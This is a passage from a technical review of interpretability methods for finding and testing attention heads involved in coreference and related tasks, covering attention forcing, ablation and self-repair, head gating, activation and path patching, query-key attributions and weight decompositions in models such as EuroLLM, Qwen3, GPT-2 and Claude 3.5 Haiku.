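where $D$ is the set of examples and $i$ and $j$ run over the token pairs that stand in the relation. A high score means that a little more attention along the relation would reduce the model's errors. The computation yields the gradients for all heads together. Maka and colleagues then test only the top 3% of combinations by forcing. For EuroLLM 9B on ContraPro, this takes 175 GPU hours in total, and across the study it saves more than 96% of the computation.

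A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an attention weight, so it may not predict what happens when the weight is forced to 0.99, which is often a huge change. On single examples, the gradient sometimes changed sign as the weight rose. Averaged over the data set, it was much more regular, at least for the three heads tested.

They compared the shortlist with exhaustive forcing in seven tests. Its average precision, which is higher when helpful combinations are near the top of the ranking, was between 0.45 and 0.68. For example, if the only three helpful combinations were in places 1, 3 and 6, the share of helpful ones down to each of those places would be 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. The measured scores show that the ranking mixes many useless combinations in with the helpful ones, but this matters little for a shortlist because forcing then sorts them out. Using the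 ordinary training loss instead gave much lower values, from 0.0008 to 0.36.

The method can only find heads that would help if they attended more. If the model relies on a head that already attends as much as it should, that head will have a small gradient and will probably not be on the shortlist.

### What the 2026 study found

Maka and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM 1.7B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. The paper's "50 phenomena" are combinations of a model, a language and one of four kinds of ambiguity:

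- the gender of a pronoun
- formal or informal "you"
- a verb that English leaves out, as in "I did"
- the ending of a noun whose verb is missing

Maka and colleagues confirmed that some heads in decoders improve translation when they attend more strongly from one related word to another. Several heads, including heads 6 and 14 in layer 18 of EuroLLM 1.7B (18-6 and 18-14), did so for more than one relation, language and kind of ambiguity. The researchers call these heads "general-purpose". They may pass on whatever information they attend to in a form that the rest of the model can use. If so, calling them coreference heads would be misleading.

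Forcing produced no significant changes for formality or noun endings. The data set doesn't mark the cue for either, so Maka and colleagues could only test links between the translated word and its English counterpart.

The central finding is that a model may not need a head's attention even when the head attends strongly. Besides the shortlist, Maka and colleagues forced the 0.3% of combinations with the highest average attention. Forcing many of these made no difference, possibly because the heads already attended enough. To check, they varied the weights of two heads in EuroLLM 1.7B from 0.01 to 0.99. If a head's present weight were ideal, accuracy should drop at lower weights and stay level at higher ones. For both heads, accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the model didn't seem to need their attention at all.

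Layer 24, head 9 (24-9) provides better evidence than layer 14, head 9 (14-9), because it links a missing verb to the place in the translation where the model earlier chose that verb. It is also in the last layer, so no later head could have made up for the change. Head 14-9 attends from the position where the model chooses the German pronoun to the token just before the English one. This is closer to matching up the two sentences than to coreference, and the token before "it" may contain nothing about the antecedent's gender. Two heads are also a small sample, and the study only raised the attention of the others. It therefore shows that strong attention is a poor guide to which heads would help if they attended more, but it provides much less evidence about how many strongly attending heads the model could do without.

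The languages also differed more in which heads improved accuracy than in which heads attended along the relation. For pronoun gender in EuroLLM 1.7B, many heads attended along the relation in all four languages, but far fewer improved accuracy in several languages.

Maka and colleagues then trained four combinations in EuroLLM 1.7B, as in the earlier study. The table gives the gains on ContraPro in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 83.1%.

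| Head | Attends to | Forced | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-4 | German antecedent | 2.84 | 2.72 |
| 18-6 | German antecedent | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 18-6 | Token before the German antecedent | 2.64 | 1.95 |
| 21-15 | English pronoun | 3.58 | 1.00 |

The gain from forcing layer 21, head 15 (21-15) suggests that by this layer, the vector at the English pronoun contains information about the antecedent, which other heads must have put there. But training recovered less than a third of the gain, so the head that works best when forced isn't necessarily the best one to train.

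They also checked a different task, using sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the house. Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The largest improvement, more than 57% in the model's preference for the right name, came from forcing layer 20, head 14 to attend to the first mention of the wrong name. Presumably this head makes the name it attends to less likely. So even when more attention to a word improves the model's prediction, the head may be using that word to rule out an answer.

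### Why one harmless ablation doesn't clear a head

If two heads each supply the information that "she" refers to Mary, and either one is enough, the model can still resolve the pronoun when only one of them is removed. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that the model depends on neither, although removing both would leave it unable to resolve the pronoun.

Real models can behave like this even when a researcher removes several heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Tom and Anna. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads took over. Only four of the eight main replacement heads had closely resembled the original three before the removal.

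Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two such heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39% of the compensation. They lower the probability of names they attend to, and after the removal they attend to those names less. The replacement heads instead attend to the names more and raise their probability. Running the model with recorded attention weights should therefore prevent much of this compensation, so it is a useful second test when an ordinary ablation has no effect.

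*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many heads in the later layers of several models, including Pythia-1B, using ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete, so removing a head usually still had a small effect on the scores for the next word. Such an effect may not change accuracy. If removing a head lowers the probability of "sie" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer. Researchers who find no change in accuracy should also report the change in probability.

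One remedy is to remove heads in groups, but there are too many groups to try. A model with 384 heads has 73,536 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by removing the known heads and then measuring how much more the model depends on each remaining head. The paper tested this method on the eight replacement heads in GPT-2 Small. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a replacement head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When it removed the three main heads first, this rose to 94%.

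If the main heads are unknown, a researcher can start by disabling many heads at once. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared making all heads attend uniformly with changing one head at a time, in 180 small transformers with two or three layers. Changing all the heads usually had a stronger effect, particularly in models with several heads of the relevant kind. But it also disables heads that have nothing to do with the relation.

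The overlap between heads isn't always large. Maka et al. (2024) forced pairs of helpful heads to attend to the antecedent together. For example, if forcing each head alone adds 3 points and forcing both adds 5, one of the 6 expected points is missing, so the overlap is 17%. The overlap was below 30% for every model, and they concluded that redundancy was limited. However, this measures overlap only in the heads' possible improvements, and heads can still duplicate each other in what they already do.

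### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search for groups of heads by training. They multiply each head's output by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, freeze the rest of the model and adjust all the gates together to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct text $y$ a high probability. The second uses the inverse of the sigmoid function, which grows with the gate, and so pushes the gates up if $\lambda$ is positive and down if it is negative. The researchers limit this push so that it mostly affects heads that make little difference to the task. They train the gates once with each sign and compare the results:

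| Gate when pushed up | Gate when pushed down | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head helps (facilitating) |
| Low | Low | The head does harm (interfering) |
| High | Low | The head makes no difference (irrelevant) |

If two heads duplicate each other, the downward push can close either gate but not both. Which one stays open may depend on the random starting values, so a single run might label one head as helpful and the other as irrelevant. Nam and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure ten times for each of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. On questions about syntax, only 0.7% to 1.5% of the heads were helpful in all ten runs, but 68% to 73% were helpful in at least one. On mathematics, 18% to 38% were helpful in all ten.

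The share of heads that were helpful in at least one run can only grow as runs are added, so it should be compared with chance. On syntax, about 26% of the heads were helpful in a typical run. If the helpful heads in each run were a random 26%, about 95% of the heads would have been helpful at least once, and practically none every time. The helpful heads therefore overlapped more across runs than chance would predict, but many different groups of heads could still do the task.

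Whether a model depends on a head seems to vary with which other heads are present, because most heads seem to matter only when certain others are missing. For a candidate coreference head, a researcher could train the gates on pronoun examples from several random starts and report how often the head is helpful. A head that isn't helpful in any run is much more likely to be irrelevant than one whose removal did no harm in a single test.

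Gating has the same limitation as removal, because a gate scales everything the head contributes. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it identifies important heads without showing what they compute. They partly address this by training gates to preserve one task and destroy another. For turning singular nouns into plurals, one set of gates reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% when the model had to follow an instruction, but only to 92% when it had to learn the task from examples. The reverse was less successful, because gates that destroyed learning from examples also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. One could similarly try to destroy a model's choice of pronouns while preserving its choice of verb forms.

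### Suppressing attention during training

All of these experiments change a model that has already been trained. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that such a model may have adapted to a head's output without needing what the head does. Removing the head would then damage the model. Experiments on a trained model also can't show whether it needed the head in order to learn.

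They trained BERT from scratch and added a penalty for attention between words that are directly linked in a dependency analysis:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between a word and its dependents, and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 0.50.

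| Attention between linked words | Training loss term on test text | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

In normal training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and the grammar score rose soon afterwards. When training penalised this attention, neither jump clearly occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. This conclusion is too strong, because the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's lead over guessing. They acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. Encouraging syntactic attention didn't improve the grammar score and made the model worse at predicting words.

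Grammatically linked words also tend to be close together, so the penalty may have harmed the model by discouraging attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would test this. For coreference, a researcher could penalise attention between annotated mentions of the same person in one model and between mentions of different people in another. This would take far more compute than an ablation, but the penalty applies to every head, so no other head could compensate by attending to the same link.

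## Tracing how heads choose a pronoun and what each one reads and writes

Disabling a head can show that a model depends on it, but not where the head's information comes from or which later heads use it. Patching can help show both. The researcher replaces the head's output with the output it produces on a slightly different sentence, then follows the effect through the model.

### Patching one pair of sentences

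*A Circuit for Plural Reference* uses pairs of prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at". A model may well continue the first with "them". For the second, "her" is much more likely, since people don't wave at bikes. The prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one word, so each position in one matches a position in the other.

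Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the "sister" sentence and record the probability of "them".
2. Run it on the "bike" sentence and save the output of every head at every token.
3. Run the "sister" sentence again, but replace one head's output at one token with the saved output from the "bike" sentence. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the probability of "them" again.

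The effect is the change in percent:

$$M = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{original}}}$$

If patching a head lowers the probability of "them" from 0.40 to 0.30, $M$ is −25. Unlike an ablation, the patch does not change whatever the head contributes equally in both sentences. The test is therefore more specific, but it can reveal only functions that differ between the two sentences.

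Path patching shows whether a head makes "them" more likely directly or by passing information to a later head, which a drop in $M$ alone can't show. The researcher changes the head's output only where a chosen target receives it, and keeps the other heads at their original values. If the target is the model's final output, this measures the head's direct effect. If patching a head lowers the probability of "them" by 25%, but by only 1% when the later heads keep their original values, the head acts almost entirely through later heads. The target can also be the query, key or value of one later head, so researchers can trace a route step by step.

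### Three kinds of head

The researchers generated 300 sentence beginnings for each condition and kept those in the "sister" condition for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They also used a second comparison, "Mary with her sister", which makes a plural pronoun less likely without changing the people involved. A regression on about 350 prompts gives these differences between the probability of the plural pronoun and that of the singular one:

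| Phrase | Plural minus singular |
|---|---|
| Mary and David | 0.33 |
| Mary and her brother | 0.13 |
| Mary with David | −0.34 |
| Mary and her bike | −0.53 |

People show similar preferences in psycholinguistic experiments. They more readily refer to two things as "they" when the things are of the same kind and are joined by "and".

In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, path patching showed that layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the choice of pronoun. Activation patching of single heads, together with their attention patterns, then led to three kinds of head:

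| Kind | Head | Attention in the "sister" sentence | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun selection | L23H12, L23H13 | "at" → "Mary" and "sister" | Strongest drop in "them", direct |
| Plurality formation | L17H9 | "at" → all of "Mary and her sister" | Changes what the selection heads read |
| Pronoun interpretation | L13H6 | "he" → "John", "her" → "Mary" | About 25%, through later components |

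The first two kinds of head attend to different words depending on the wording of the sentence. In the "bike" sentence, L23H12 attends only to "Mary", and L17H9 attends to the phrase only up to "her". With "Mary with her sister", L17H9 attends to "Mary" and "with" but barely to "sister".

L13H6, the counterpart of BERT's coreference head, has the attention pattern that most resembles coreference links, but it doesn't directly determine which pronoun the model produces. Scoring heads by their attention between pronouns and antecedents would probably pick out L13H6 and miss the heads that directly determine the pronoun.

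However, the experiment barely tests what L13H6's coreference links are for. "Her" comes before "sister" or "bike", so under the causal mask everything the model computes at "her" is the same in both sentences, and patching there changes nothing. "He" refers to John in both. The researchers found considerable effects only when they patched the last token or the changed word, so the 25% presumably comes from something L13H6 does at those positions. Testing the links would require a pair with different antecedents, such as "Mary and her sister" and "Mary and his sister", followed by a question about whose sister it was.

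The researchers also found that the more a selection head attended to "sister" relative to "Mary", the more the model preferred the plural pronoun, with a correlation of 0.78 for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13. They call the attention pattern a direct reflection of the choice. But they calculated each correlation over the "sister" and "bike" sentences together, and these two groups differ in both attention and preference. That difference can produce a high correlation even if attention and preference are unrelated within each group. Separate correlations for each group would be more convincing.

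### Keys and values, but not queries

A selection head attends from "at" to "sister" if the query at "at" matches the key at "sister", and it then copies information from the value at "sister". The researchers patched the query, key and value separately. Patching the key or the value at "sister" made "them" much less likely, while patching the query at "at" made no difference.

This is plausible for these sentences, because the query can represent roughly the same thing in both, such as someone John might wave at. But the comparison partly guarantees the result, because "sister" and "bike" are different words and so have different keys and values. The patch replaces information about a sister with information about a bike, which could make "them" less likely even if the model never represented Mary and her sister as a group. A stricter test would take the replacement key and value from "Mary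 with her sister", where the word is the same and only its context differs.

Qwen3 also shares keys and values between heads. The 1.7B model has 16 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set. If the numbering starts at 0, as is usual, heads 12 and 13 share a set. Patching that set changes both selection heads, whereas patching one head's query changes only that head, so the comparison may favour keys and values. Sharing a set also makes the two heads less independent than they seem.

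The proposed route from L17H9 to the selection heads also has a gap. The published maps show L17H9 attending from "at" to the plural phrase, and a head adds its output at the token it attends from. Anything L17H9 adds at "at" would reach the selection heads mainly through their query there, and that query had no effect. To change the value at "sister", L17H9 has to add its output at "sister", so its attention from "sister" matters more for this route than its attention from "at".

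The attention patterns were the same with a second template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at". The researchers also found all three kinds of head in Qwen3-0.6B. For GPT-2 medium, they show selection and plurality heads but no interpretation head. All the sentences join exactly two nouns, so the results may not extend to a text that mentions John in one sentence and Mary in the next, then refers to them as "they". The researchers acknowledge that the circuit may not be specific to coreference and that a late feed-forward layer strongly affects the pronoun in a way they can't yet explain.

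### The circuit that introduced path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching in 2022 to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. For the comparison sentences, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads of seven kinds. The main steps are:

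1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the final "to", four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, layer first) attend to the second "John" and pass this information on.
3. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) use it to avoid "John". They give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output.

Here the information reaches the name movers through their queries, unlike in the plural circuit. This is because only the second "John" shows which name is wrong, and the causal mask prevents it from changing the keys at the first "John" and "Mary". In the plural sentences, "sister" or "bike" supplies the decisive information at the position the selection heads read.

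When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But the circuit is incomplete. The researchers found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the original preference.

They also used the circuit to construct misleading texts. If the model picks the right name partly because it occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. With a similar sentence about John, the share was 0.4%. So the circuit seems to detect repetition, which happens to identify the recipient in the original sentences. This is a reason not to treat it as a circuit for coreference, even though the task involves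 keeping track of people.

### What a head matches

Patching can show that a key matters, but not what about the word makes it match. Query-key attributions, which Kamath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, split a head's score into parts that a person can often interpret. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each token's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as names that follow "Aunt". If feature $a$ has direction $d_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at token $i$, the score is

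$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,\frac{d_a W^Q (W^K)^\top d_b^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{remainder}$$

Each term measures how much one feature of the attending token and one feature of the attended token add to the score. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the autoencoder doesn't capture.

In "Mary left because she", the example head gave "Mary" a score of 3 and "left" a score of 1. Suppose "Mary" gets 1.8 of its 3 points from matching "female" with "female name", 0.7 from matching "pronoun" with "person", and 0.5 from a general preference for early words. If that preference also adds 0.5 to the score of "left", it doesn't help explain why "she" attends to "Mary" rather than "left". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that their method explains scores, while the attention weights depend on how the scores of all the words compare. They have to look for such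 competition between words by hand.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward did so partly because they matched names in general and partly because they matched names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the keys of the heads involved. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead.

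This effect required intervening on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of all other heads was frozen, so other heads had probably been compensating. The experiment supports the explanation of what these heads match, but it is much weaker evidence about any single head.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find heads that compare a thing with a property. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others if they don't match. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. A researcher who tested them only on fruit might conclude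 that they encode the relation between objects and colours.

### One head on many texts

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for seeing what a head does outside a chosen task. The tool displays a head's attention across a large collection of texts, shows the words the head attends from and to most, groups similar examples, and computes query-key attributions for any pair of words. A corresponding analysis of the output-value side shows which features the head reads and writes.

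An early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why this is useful. Earlier work described it as helping to measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The year behaviour seems obvious but has an unexpected limit, since the head links the two parts strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

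Another head responds to cities that don't belong to the country they are listed under. Its word graph could mislead someone into thinking that it links cities to their countries, because it often attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say that all are in a certain country, although one isn't. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with 20% by chance.

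This comes from the head's query and key matrices. A country's query has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. The head's input vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

In one text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave a weight of 0.87 to the link from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. The link reflected a relation between two countries, though it would have counted as an error against an annotation of the words.

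Luger and colleagues don't consider this a full description of the head, because many of its strongest examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern. The 98% figure comes from sentences designed to reveal the behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's attention the pattern explains elsewhere. A coreference head chosen on constructed sentences also needs to be checked on ordinary text.

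### What a head writes toward the answer

Because attention weights don't show what a head moves, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they add to the model's preference for the right answer. Their method, called LOCOS, computes

$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\; v_j W^O u_y^\top$$

where $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to score the answer $y$ as the next token. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ covers where the head reads, and the rest of the formula covers how far the information it moves favours the answer.

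In their illustration, a text mentions the Eiffel Tower in connection with someone called Yuki, and the answer to a question is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is unrelated to "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about 0. Another head gives it a weight of only 0.08, but its output strongly promotes "Yuki", and its $\phi$ is 1.3. Ranking by attention weight would put the first head above the second, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

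LOCOS sums $\phi$ over the passage containing the answer and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. This removes heads that promote the answer regardless of which text they attend to. The relation index for semantic induction heads serves a similar purpose, but LOCOS uses the value at the attended word, which is what the head moves.

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on questions that share few words with the relevant passage. They replaced the queries of the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B with average ones and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

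| Heads changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by an earlier attention-based method | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention, with LOCOS's subtraction | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Changing random heads had little effect, and the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts after losing the LOCOS heads. The method in the third row uses the same subtraction as LOCOS but ignores what the heads write, and it accounts for about half of LOCOS's advantage over the earlier method. In Gemma-3-27B, this attention-only version did better than LOCOS. Changing its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. What a head writes is therefore useful evidence, but including it doesn't always improve the ranking.

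The ranking is also more informative about the group of heads than about individual heads. Only two of its ten best heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the ten best by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the heads as a circuit that matters collectively.

One could apply LOCOS to pronouns by measuring how much a head writes toward "them" rather than "her" when it reads "Mary and her sister". This should find heads like L23H12. It would probably miss L13H6, because LOCOS measures only what a head adds directly to the output. In path patching, the direct effects on the pronoun came from layer 23.

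### Is the single head the right unit?

All these methods describe what a head does, but one head can have several functions, and several heads can share the same function. The line-length head, for example, has three behaviours. Luger and colleagues point out that these needn't interfere with one another. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write each kind of information in a different direction, and later layers can read each kind separately.

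One way to look inside a head is to split its query-key matrix into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$W^Q (W^K)^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i u_k)(x_j v_k)$$

Each term pairs one direction in the attending token's vector with one direction in the attended token's vector, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that pairing. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. The same decomposition works for the output-value matrix.

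In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined the directions within head 9.6, one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small. One direction responds almost only to the first token of the text. Another separates names (average value 3.52) from words for actions (−4.44). A third responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention (5.22 for the first "Kevin" in one sentence and 2.07 for the second). The label "name mover" describes the combined effect of these directions, none of which moves names by itself.

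Ahmad and colleagues then trained a mask that kept as few directions as possible across the whole model. About 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy on indirect object identification, compared with 79% for the full model. What each direction does is less certain, because they inferred it from the words that activate the direction, and they acknowledge that they haven't established what each one causes.

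They also found directions that favour "he" or "she" as the next word, and changing the strength of these directions reversed every pronoun prediction they tested. But almost any model will output "he" if a direction that favours "he" is made strong enough, so this result shows how the model produces the pronoun without explaining how it identifies whom the pronoun refers to.

The same head can also perform the same function in response to different signals in different sentences. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a way to find the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a word, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined it. The refined method pairs each earlier component with each direction of the head, then removes the most important pairs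 one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pairs are the signals. The method needs only one run of the model on one sentence, with no comparison sentence.

In GPT-2 Small, when the prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and name mover head 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A description of head 9.9 based on one order of the names would therefore be wrong for the other. Pythia-160M's circuits depend more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

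A language model generated these descriptions from examples of each signal. In a statistical test, the descriptions fit better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This decline is a concern for interpreting larger models this way. Another difficulty arises when a head has to handle more features than it has dimensions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a small trained head of this kind, most directions still match a single feature, but the weakest one represents several.

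Splitting heads doesn't help if a function is spread over more than one of them. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences of names in which one name occurs twice and the other once. A one-layer model with a single head narrowed the answer down to the two names but couldn't choose between them. With two heads it was always right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other roughly their difference:

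$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

The wrong name cancels out only when the model adds the two heads' outputs. The training data contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model learned a general rule. But the example shows how two heads can divide a task that someone might expect a single head to do.

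*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weight matrices of a real language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. Most pieces of the query and key matrices extended over several heads in a layer. One pair of pieces produced attention to recent words, and removing its contribution destroyed this attention in every head of the layer that had a clear preference for such words. Another pair linked forms of "to be" to a preceding "it", as in "it is raining". Someone searching for coreference heads could easily mistake this for a link to an antecedent.

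This is good evidence that heads can share a mechanism, but not that a function can be undetectable in every individual head. One head in the layer gave most of its attention to the previous word, so an ordinary search would have found that head. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions can be seen only by examining several heads together, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case in a large language model.

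Luger and colleagues also doubt that smaller units are always better. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but in other texts it also finds whichever earlier content the model is about to repeat. The two cases involve different features, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour. If so, splitting the head by feature would break that behaviour up.

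One could decompose L13H6's links from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" and check whether they depend on the same directions. If they do, and these directions also link pronouns to antecedents in ordinary news articles, they would be a better candidate for encoding coreference than the whole head. If each link depends on different directions, such as one for male names and another for female names, the head may only be matching gender.
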